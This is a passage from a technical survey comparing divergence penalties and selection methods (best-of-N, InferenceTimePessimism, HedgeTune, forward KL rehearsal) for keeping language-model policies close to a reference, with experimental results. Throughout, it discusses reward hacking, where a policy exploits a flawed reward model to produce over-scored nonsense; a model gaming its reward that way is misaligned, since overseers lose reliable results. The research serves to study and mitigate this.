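Across 44 combinations of language model, task and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism scored higher in 28 and best-of-N in 15, with one tie. With the two smaller reward models, InferenceTimePessimism led in 20 of 22 cases. With the two larger ones, best-of-N led in 14 of 22. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but best-of-N's lead of more than 10 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM exceeds it. On one GSM8K question that the paper examines in detail, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-N with a large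 enough N would always select a right answer.

The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because it used its best β while best-of-N had a fixed N. The paper reports that the two methods perform about equally well when N is well chosen. It suggests that this is because every answer was either right or wrong, the case where theory predicts little difference. A small test on open-ended questions from AlpacaEval was too noisy to show which method was better. The experiments therefore support the claim that InferenceTimePessimism is stable at large N, but not that it can beat a well-tuned best-of-N.

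Hsu and colleagues ran a similar comparison up to N = 1,024 and found that InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Their method, Best-of-Tails, uses a family of divergences that ranges from KL to chi-squared, and it moves towards chi-squared when many of a prompt's responses score near the maximum. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline at large N.

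However, their formula for the chi-squared policy has no cut-off. It makes a response's density ratio proportional to its score, and the penalty's coefficient cancels out. In the five-score example, the top response would get 32% of the probability and the bottom one 8%. If their experiments used this formula, the early plateau may not be a property of InferenceTimePessimism.

### Measuring win rate instead of reward

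*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the original analysis, which Block co-wrote, underrates best-of-N. It judges a method by how often the selected response is better than one from π_ref, instead of by the selected response's average true reward. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model ranks two responses from π_ref wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm, while the chi-squared policy, even with the best β, can do worse than the paper's own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

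The results differ because the earlier worst cases rely on rare responses with large reward differences. These responses hardly affect a win rate, which counts a disastrous response as a single loss, just like one that is only slightly worse than the response it is compared with. Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, but a poor one if the concern is rare, very harmful responses.

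Best-of-N can still over-optimise under this measure when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's alternative draws N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M. As N grows, this approaches the quantilizer described earlier, with q = 1/M. The method also uses an f-divergence, the average of max(0, u − M) under π_ref, which is zero unless the density ratio u exceeds M for some responses.

With M = 500, the quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 499, and its response outscores a random one from π_ref about 99.9% of the time. Both figures are almost the same as for best-of-1,000. Unlike in best-of-N, drawing more samples does not raise the limit on the density ratio.

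### Choosing N with true-reward labels

Another option is to measure where best-of-N starts to do harm. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and finds the N where average true reward stops rising. With T(v) for the average true reward at proxy rank v, that N satisfies

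∫ T(v) (1 + N ln v) v^(N−1) dv = 0, with v from 0 to 1

HedgeTune needs no divergence penalty, but it does need true scores, which could come from a stronger and more expensive judge.

Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the best N easy to find. This needs a further condition, such as T(v) having at most one turning point. For example, if responses are good only when they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, best-of-N returns a good response 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. A search that stops at the first peak would miss the later improvement.

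HedgeTune can also tune two softer versions of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N samples at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores, which approximates the KL-regularised policy. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution, generates one more sample than that, and returns the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. Both methods therefore give results close to those of a KL penalty, and neither uses chi-squared.

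In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on preference data with 25% of the labels corrupted. Tuning the temperature avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to sample from π_ref.

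*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also builds on the KL-regularised policy, but adjusts the reference model's temperature and the weight given to each reward model in an ensemble. In its tests on mathematics and questions about images, calibrating those weights reduced reward hacking without losing the benefits of alignment.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared policy treats two responses with the same proxy reward alike, even if one looks like ordinary text and the other does not. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead use a form of pessimism that involves no divergence and lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. At sampling time, they subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the proxy reward and return the highest-scoring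 response.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, training the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
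| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination did best and fell only 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the scores, so the gains there don't come from using the reward model better.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 1,000 was a long, wrong one that ignored the required format, and the familiarity penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

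The predictor must also be imperfect to be useful. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately than smaller ones but gave lower final accuracy on GSM8K (78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2%), apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Yu and colleagues consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, but their main experiments compare caution only with ordinary best-of-N.

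## Penalties that stop the model losing what it could already do

A policy can also move away from π_ref by dropping responses that π_ref gives. KL and chi-squared do little to stop this, while forward KL keeps pushing a response's probability back up however rare it becomes. This matters when a program marks answers right or wrong, because training then often raises a model's accuracy on the first try but lowers the number of problems it can solve when given many tries. In experiments from 2025, rehearsing the starting model's own correct answers with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon prevented much of this loss. But these two divergences barely limit new behaviour, so they do little to protect against a flawed reward.

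### How hard each penalty pulls a response back

During training, the slope of the penalty matters more than the total penalty for reducing a response's probability to zero, which is small under KL and chi-squared and unbounded under forward KL. The table shows how fast each divergence falls as the log-probability of a response that has become unlikely rises again, per unit of the response's probability under π_ref.

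| Divergence | Pull | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | −u ln u | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Chi-squared | 2u(1 − u) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −½u ln(2u/(u + 1)) | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Forward KL | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under the first three penalties, the pull to restore the response weakens as the response becomes rarer. The reward can't restore it either, because the policy hardly ever samples it. Only forward KL pulls harder as the response becomes rarer.

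Forward KL still does not strictly guarantee that a response keeps its probability. If a response falls from 1% to 0.01%, forward KL is only 0.036, compared with 0.009 for reverse KL. At β = 0.05, the forward KL penalty is about 0.002, which a small gain in average reward would outweigh. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, shows that no response's probability can fall by more than √(D/2), where D is the forward KL. But the same bound holds for reverse KL, and it only ensures that a 1% response keeps some probability if D is below 0.0002.

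### DPO with other divergences

Wang and colleagues worried that KL training makes a model's responses too similar. They replaced the logarithm in DPO's loss with f′(u) for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and three α-divergences, and called the result f-DPO. They first trained GPT-2-large on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. KL gave the least varied text and forward KL the most.

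They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Accuracy here is presumably how often the trained policy ranks a pair of responses the way people did. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses resemble one another, so a lower score means they are more diverse.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
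|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Jensen–Shannon is nearly indistinguishable from KL. Forward KL is the most diverse, but it may have kept its diversity by learning little, since guessing would score 50%. The formulas are consistent with this. With β = 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response, DPO must make the rejected response 22,000 times rarer to imply a reward gap of 1, while the forward KL version must make it only 11 times rarer. The table has one row per divergence, so it doesn't show whether KL with a larger β would have reached the same diversity at higher accuracy.

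Wang and colleagues also tried these penalties with PPO. Training was unstable when they subtracted forward KL or Jensen–Shannon from the reward, which they attribute to the wide range of the penalty values. Another possible cause is their printed formula, which subtracts βf(u) from the reward for responses sampled from π without dividing f(u) by u. For forward KL, this means adding β ln u, which rewards the policy for moving away from π_ref. Training worked better when they added the divergence to the loss as a separate term.

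### Rehearsing problems the model already solves

Interest in these divergences grew with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. RLVR tends to raise pass@1, but it can lower pass@k below the starting model's when k is large.

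Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute part of this loss of ability to reverse KL and use other divergences to prevent it. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem using π_ref. Problems that a Llama model solves at least six times (seven for a Qwen model) form a "near-perfect" set. They then sample one more answer to each problem in this set and remove the problem if that answer is wrong.

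Training then maximises reward on the harder problems, with no divergence penalty. The near-perfect problems contribute no reward, and their only loss is forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed on the stored answers. For forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers. It also avoids running the reference model during training.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries on the Bird dataset. Spider is a second SQL dataset with different databases. The last column averages pass@8, pass@16 or pass@64 over six mathematics tests, which the training did not cover. "Single" is the accuracy of one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token.

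| Training | Bird, single | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| α = 0.2, split data | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| Forward KL, split data | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
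| Jensen–Shannon, split data | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Bird itself, forward KL was no better than reverse KL at 16 attempts, but it scored 5 points higher on Spider and 12.5 points higher on mathematics. No method in the table kept the starting model's pass@16 on either SQL dataset.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics. With Jensen–Shannon, Llama averaged 54.2 over many attempts and 22.1 over single attempts, compared with 49.6 and 20.1 with reverse KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.7 over many attempts and 42.3 over single attempts with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 68.0 and 40.6 with reverse KL.

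A separate test used a model built to write SQL in five distinct styles. After training with reverse KL, the model wrote most of its answers in one style. Training with forward KL preserved far more of the variety.

These comparisons change more than the divergence. The reverse KL baseline applied its penalty to every problem and used the policy's own samples, whereas the new methods rehearsed stored answers to easy problems. The α = 0.2 row helps separate the two effects, because that divergence is close to reverse KL and also tolerates dropped responses. With the split data, it achieved about three-quarters of forward KL's advantage on mathematics, so much of that gain seems to come from the rehearsal. On Spider, it achieved none of the pass@16 advantage, and the score rose steadily as α moved towards forward KL, so the divergence mattered there.

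The baseline may not have used reverse KL's gradient. Li and colleagues implemented it in the standard GRPO way, which usually means placing the K3 estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues showed that this gives the gradient of forward KL for each token. If the baseline was implemented this way, both sides of the comparison used forward KL and differed in the prompts and samples they applied it to. An average over the policy's own samples does little to protect an answer the policy has lost, because that answer no longer appears in those samples.

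The results also depend on how many problems are rehearsed. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both reward and rehearsal, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4. When they rehearsed only the 692 problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, about 8% of the data, pass@16 was 73.5 and single-answer accuracy was 61.4. They recommend this second setting with Jensen–Shannon.

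### Why right-or-wrong rewards lead to collapse

With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that adding a KL penalty should favour the varied policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. As β shrinks, it approaches the *filtered policy*, which is the reference policy π_ref with the wrong answers removed. The filtered policy has the smallest KL divergence from π_ref of any policy that is always correct.

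Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limits of real models. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer, but it may be unable to give all the correct answers in the right proportions while never giving a wrong one. It must then trade accuracy against variety, and a small β favours accuracy. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy outweighs up to 10 nats of extra KL.

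For example, a toy model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it, so the first token can affect the last only through the middle one. The nine correct sequences have a combined probability of about 35% under π_ref. After training at β = 0.2, 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6%.

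The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. If such a model is always correct, the middle token has to determine the last one, so the model can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. It could produce three by always starting and ending with 0 and letting the middle token vary. This policy is as accurate as producing only 000 and has a lower KL divergence from π_ref, so it scores higher on the objective. The last stage of the collapse must therefore be a failure of gradient ascent. Dymetman found a similar failure in a model without the memory limit, and greatly reduced it by starting from the solution for a larger β.

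As a remedy, Dymetman proposes minimising forward KL from the filtered policy to the trained one. In the toy model, the policy with the lowest forward KL kept its variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than π_ref.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimal policy itself often lacks diversity, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. With a KL penalty and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. When two answers have equal rewards, training keeps their original ratio, so a correct answer that π_ref rarely gives stays rare relative to a common one.

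### Staying near a reference and matching a target

Forward KL's reputation for preserving variety comes from the task that Go and colleagues studied, in which developers choose a target distribution p and train the model to minimise D_f(π ‖ p). If the model can represent p exactly, every divergence has the same solution, p, and the choice of divergence affects only how training approaches it. For a model too limited to represent p, the choice also affects which parts of p are lost. When the divergence is instead a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the choice changes the optimal policy.

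For reverse KL the two tasks are equivalent. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, with π* for the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

so maximising the left side minimises reverse KL to π*. Forward KL has no such equivalence. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training with a forward KL penalty doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL to any target, and that its optimal policy may not cover every kind of good answer.

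*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a limit on how much variety a forward KL penalty preserves. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, the others together keep a probability of at most

β(1 − p)/Δ

where p is the best strategy's probability under π_ref. Take two equally common strategies with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.01. The weaker one keeps 4.8% under forward KL and 0.005% under reverse KL. Forward KL preserves about a thousand times more of it, but the policy still gives the other strategy 95% of the time.

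A forward KL penalty also preserves wrong answers. If π_ref is right 1% of the time and β = 0.05, the optimal policy is still wrong 4.9% of the time, compared with about 0.00002% under reverse KL. If the target is the filtered policy instead of π_ref, forward KL preserves only correct answers. Li and colleagues' method is closer to this, because it stores only correct answers.

The filtered policy can't be the target for reverse KL, because the divergence is always infinite when a language model gives every wrong answer some probability and the filtered policy gives it none. Forward KL stays finite but requires samples from the target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls intractable. With an answer checker, developers can get such samples by drawing answers from π_ref and discarding the wrong ones, although this takes many draws when correct answers are rare.

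Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead reweighted the policy's own samples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and tested it on 200 others. They trained towards the filtered policy, using divergences that ranged from nearly forward KL to nearly reverse KL. The divergences near reverse KL matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt. A divergence a quarter of the way from forward to reverse KL gave the highest pass@256 of any method, but lower first-attempt accuracy. Ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty was already behind the untrained model at 16 attempts per problem, and for one problem it produced 16 identical proofs.

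A strong reverse KL penalty also helped. GRPO with β = 0.1 made only three problems unsolvable within the sampling budget, as many as the method near forward KL, although that method had better pass@k. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the penalty's strength matters as well as its direction. Kruszewski and colleagues had to clip large rewards for rare correct answers to keep training stable. They tested only one task and one starting model.

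Other comparisons give conflicting results about which direction works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL did better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did clearly better, but it measured distance from a modified version of the current policy, not from π_ref.

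### Protecting old behaviour and limiting new behaviour

The methods that best preserve the model's old answers do little to limit new ones. Forward KL's penalty levels off for responses that π_ref almost never gave, and Li and colleagues apply no penalty to hard problems. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model, nothing would stop the model from producing nonsense that scores highly.

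Some remedies for lost diversity would make over-scored nonsense more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of good answers that are rare under π_ref, so that the optimal policy gives them as often as a common good answer. At β = 0.05, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million needs a bonus of 0.58 to match one with a probability of 0.1. The bonus cancels the KL penalty for being rare, which is safe only if the reward correctly identifies good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. The resulting policy gives outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so a rare answer that is over-scored would again get a large share.

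A natural alternative is to add a steep penalty on new responses to forward KL. With ½χ² plus forward KL, the optimal density ratio is

u = (s + √(s² + 4))/2, with s = (r̂ − λ)/β

If most responses have the same score and keep roughly their original probabilities, a rare response that scores 20β higher becomes about 20 times as likely, and one that scores 20β lower keeps 5% of its original probability. Under KL, the odds of the first would rise, and the odds of the second would fall, by the factor of 485 million given earlier.

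Laidlaw and colleagues may have used this combination by accident in the chi-squared runs of their RLHF experiment, but they did not report diversity. DPO+SFT is another combination, because its supervised term equals forward KL up to sign and a constant. Barla and colleagues measured its win rates, but not whether the model had lost any answers.

Li and colleagues tested a two-sided form of Jensen–Shannon that applies one half of the divergence to stored answers on easy problems and the other half to the policy's new answers on hard ones. It did about as well as the version in the table on Bird (71.9 against 72.4 at 16 attempts) and better on Spider (86.7 against 84.1). But the half applied to new answers is bounded, so a large reward error would outweigh it.

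Preserving old behaviour can also preserve unwanted behaviour from π_ref. In the combined penalty above, the response that keeps 5% of its probability could demonstrate a useful skill, or it could be a harmful reply that training was meant to remove. Rehearsing only checked answers avoids this, but it requires a reliable way to check them.

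## What a steeper penalty costs, and the case for keeping KL

A chi-squared penalty becomes hard to estimate as responses get longer, because 1 + χ² is a product of per-token factors, while KL is a sum of per-token terms. It also keeps a policy to responses its reference already gives fairly often, which limits the harm from a bad reward but also prevents much of the gain from a good one. Recent theory shows that KL also has strong guarantees if developers lower the reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. Many recipes for training on checkable answers have dropped the divergence penalty altogether.

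### Growth with length

Suppose that at every token the policy's distribution has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from π_ref's, independently of the text so far. By the approximation for small log-ratios, KL is then about 0.005 per token. Over T tokens KL adds up to 0.005T. The density ratio of the whole response is a product of T token ratios, so the coverage coefficient is a product as well:

1 + χ² = 1.01^T

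| Tokens | KL | χ² | Share of responses that supply half of the average density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 144 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 21,000 | 0.08% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 440 million | 0.0004% |

The last column assumes the log-ratio is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a sum of many small terms. At 2,000 tokens, half of the average comes from about four responses in a million. A batch of 1,000 samples will almost always miss them, so its estimate of χ² will usually be far too low. The same batch would give an estimate of the KL, which is 10, with a standard error of about 0.14.

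Gradients have the same problem, since the chi-squared deduction for a response is proportional to u − 1, so a few responses can outweigh the rest of the batch. *Importance sampling* has this problem too. It reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy and weights each one by the density ratio between the current version and the earlier one. *RL-PLUS* (2025) proves that the variance of that weight equals the chi-squared divergence between the two versions. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the product formula above for independent tokens.

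Real log-ratios can be much larger than in this example. On competition mathematics problems, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured an average log-ratio between a model's first-turn and second-turn policies of 0.13 per token and 142 per response. If the per-response figure is an average under the policy in the numerator, the coverage coefficient is at least e^142, or about 10^62. The paper calls response-level weighting infeasible.

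On long responses, chi-squared can also penalise a mild shift more than the kind of nonsense it was meant to catch. At about 1,250 tokens, the mild shift in the table has a chi-squared divergence of 250,000, the same as the earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-million nonsense response half the time. At 2,000 tokens, the mild shift's chi-squared divergence is more than 1,700 times that of the nonsense policy, while its KL divergence is 1.6 times as large.

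### Clipping and token-level penalties

The usual remedy is to limit the ratio. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) lists three ways to do this: capping the ratio at a maximum, discarding samples whose ratio is outside a range, or clipping the ratio to a narrow band around 1. All three reduce variance by ignoring the size of extreme ratios, which a steep penalty depends on. With β = 0.05 and density ratios capped at 100, the halved chi-squared deduction never exceeds about 5, so a response that the reward model over-scores by 10 would still be worth giving, however rare it was under π_ref.

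Another option is to use token ratios, which *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes as standard for importance sampling. In the 2,000-token example, the token-level chi-squared divergences sum to only 20. But the earlier guarantee against reward errors requires the chi-squared divergence for whole responses, which makes the multiplier √(1 + χ²) about 21,000. Using the token-level total instead would give 4.6.

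Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose an intermediate form of importance sampling that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. This corrects for the earlier text without adding noise from the later text. With the values above, the weight's variance at token 100 of a 500-token response is 1.7, compared with 144 if the product covers the whole response. At the last token the two variances are equal. The spread of the product's logarithm grows with the square root of the token's position, so they widen the clipping range at the same rate. Their method had the best average score in tests on mathematics with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, but the answers were checkable, so the tests did not measure over-optimisation.

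Token-level versions of chi-squared are already in use. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalises the variance of the token ratio instead of clipping it, on the grounds that clipping limits what the model can learn from low-probability tokens. That variance is a chi-squared divergence from the policy that generated the samples, so the penalty limits each update but not the total distance from π_ref.

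*Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026), on diffusion language models, compares token probabilities with those of a reference policy. For tokens with unusually large positive log-ratios only, it adds a term labelled chi-squared to the usual KL penalty. The term squares a rescaled log-ratio, so it grows much more slowly than a true chi-squared penalty. The formula also subtracts a centre from each log-ratio. If that centre is the average for the response, the added term would be zero for a response whose tokens all became 10% more likely, however long it was.

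### Behaviour that the reference rarely shows

A penalty that keeps rare nonsense rare also keeps rare skills rare. Suppose π_ref uses a correct method once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for using it and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.05, KL lets the policy use the method almost every time. Halved chi-squared limits it to about 0.2% of the time, because no density ratio can exceed 21. A strong chi-squared penalty therefore suits a reference policy that is already capable, but is a poor fit for training meant to teach something new.

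Lowering the coefficient helps but removes some of the protection. For the policy to use the method half the time, β must be about 0.11 under KL and 0.0002 under halved chi-squared. At those settings, a one-in-a-million nonsense response that also scores 1 would appear 1% of the time under KL and 0.5% under chi-squared, a small difference. Chi-squared keeps its advantage only against errors larger than the real gains. If the nonsense response scored 2, it would appear 99% of the time under KL and 1% under chi-squared.

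The reply to this objection is that rare behaviour is also where a learned reward is least reliable. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses, of which about two would use the rare method, so the method's score depends almost entirely on how the reward model generalises. This reply is strong when the reward comes from human comparisons but weak when a program checks the result, because the checker is as reliable for a rare answer as for a common one.

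With learned rewards, developers can also train in stages, using each trained policy as the reference for the next round. At β = 0.05, the rare method would rise from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4.4%, then 89%. Before the third round, the one-in-a-million nonsense would have reached 0.04%, so 10,000 fresh comparisons would include about nine examples for people to reject. This requires three rounds of labelling instead of one.

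### KL with a cautious reward

The earlier case against KL assumed that training maximises the fitted reward as it stands. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, change the reward instead of the penalty. They fit a reward model to noisy scores for responses from π_ref, subtract a deduction that grows with the uncertainty of each score, and then apply the ordinary KL formula. To come within Δ of the best achievable value of reward minus penalty, this method needs a number of samples of order

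D²/(βΔ)

where D² measures how well the data determine the rewards of one policy, the optimal one. Earlier results with the same dependence on Δ needed good coverage of every policy. The sample size must also grow in proportion to coverage for any method, as Zhao and colleagues prove with a nearly matching lower bound.

The proof first bounds the shortfall by the average squared reward error under some policy between the optimal and trained policies, divided by β. Nothing is known about that intermediate policy without the deduction, which ensures with high probability that the adjusted reward is never too high. The average squared error is then greatest under the optimal policy, so coverage of that policy is enough.

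The deduction penalises rare responses through the reward rather than through the divergence. In the simplest case, where one response's score gives no information about another's, the deduction is proportional to 1/√π_ref, so a response with a probability of one in a million loses 316 times as much as one with a probability of 0.1.

The deduction can be more selective than chi-squared when responses share features. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a rare response combines the features of two common ones, and its reward is the sum of theirs. Data on the common responses therefore determine the rare one's reward, so the policy can safely make it far more likely. Chi-squared would penalise that increase as heavily as it would for any equally rare response. However, uncertainty is hard to measure in a large neural network, and Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics for doing so.

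The second result seems to support steep penalties even more strongly. If f″ never falls below some positive number α, training on the fitted reward without a deduction needs only about 1/(αβΔ) samples and no coverage condition. Halved chi-squared meets this requirement with α = 1, but KL doesn't, because its f″ is 1/u, which shrinks towards zero as u grows. For halved chi-squared, the shortfall is at most ε²/(2β), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under π_ref.

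In the earlier example, the reward model gives a score of 1 to a worthless, one-in-a-million response. At β = 0.05, the KL-trained policy falls 0.69 short of the best achievable value of true reward minus the KL penalty, while the chi-squared policy falls at most 0.00001 short of the best achievable value of true reward minus the chi-squared penalty.

Both results measure shortfall on an objective that includes the penalty. With a strongly convex f, the result does not depend on coverage because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the optimal and trained policies both stay close to π_ref. In the rare-method example, a policy that uses the method 0.2% of the time has no shortfall under halved chi-squared with β = 0.05, although its true reward is 0.002 out of a possible 1.

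When policies are judged on true reward alone, the bound depends on coverage again, because the shortfall then also includes the penalty on a better policy. If that policy's divergence from π_ref is χ², the best β gives a bound of ε√χ², the same square-root dependence as in the earlier guarantees for chi-squared and χPO. Since ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the number of samples needed to bring the bound down to Δ grows like χ²/Δ². The KL result also leaves out the corresponding penalty, β · KL.

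Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated problems and a task built from images of handwritten digits, and the results agreed with it. Under KL, poor coverage increased the shortfall, while under chi-squared the curves for good and poor coverage soon converged. None of the tests involved a language model or measured the unpenalised reward.

### Fresh comparisons

Coverage matters less if people keep comparing the current policy's responses. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* proves that in this setting the total shortfall over T rounds, again counting the penalty as part of the goal, grows only logarithmically with T. Its first algorithm raises the scores of uncertain responses, the opposite of pessimism, because the next comparisons can correct any mistake. The result covers every f with the barrier property described earlier, so it excludes pure chi-squared and total variation.

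Within this class, the choice of f changes only the constants. One of them is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)), where u is the density ratio. This expression equals 1 for KL. For forward KL it equals u, so the bound worsens as the largest density ratio grows. For the paper's mixed penalty it equals 1/(1 + 2u), which is below 1 but close to it for any response that the policy has nearly dropped.

A second algorithm's bound contains the average of 1/f″(u) under π_ref, which is 1 for KL and at most ⅓ for the mixed penalty. The paper's mixed penalty is three times as strong as KL for small changes, so tripling the KL coefficient would reduce that part of the bound just as much. The mixed penalty also gave smaller shortfalls than KL in simulations with ten possible responses per prompt, but this too may be due to its strength rather than its shape.

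### What developers use

The first language-model work with a KL penalty adjusted β by at most 2% per update to hold KL near a target. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for checkable rewards, to no KL term. One widely used open codebase sets β to 0.05 by default. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used 0.1 for almost all its applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering.

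Training for tool-using agents has moved furthest from KL. According to Lambert, *GLM-5* (2026) removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues measured the trade-off for *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training command-line agents. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) also trains command-line agents without a KL penalty.

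Lambert gives two reasons. The first is that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The second is that in long agent runs, drift between the policy that generates the samples and the policy that training updates is a more pressing problem. In the Tmax runs, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Developers now discard tokens on which those two policies disagree too much. This limits each step but not the total distance after thousands of steps, so it can't replace a divergence penalty as protection against a flawed reward.

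A policy trained without a penalty does not necessarily move far from the reference. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0 in which KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes, while the checkable reward kept improving. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, and that the forward KL on the new task predicts how much a model forgets (R² of 0.96). But as Dymetman notes, the objective with β = 0 contains no reference to the original model, so nothing in it keeps the policy close, and severe forgetting is possible.

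### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

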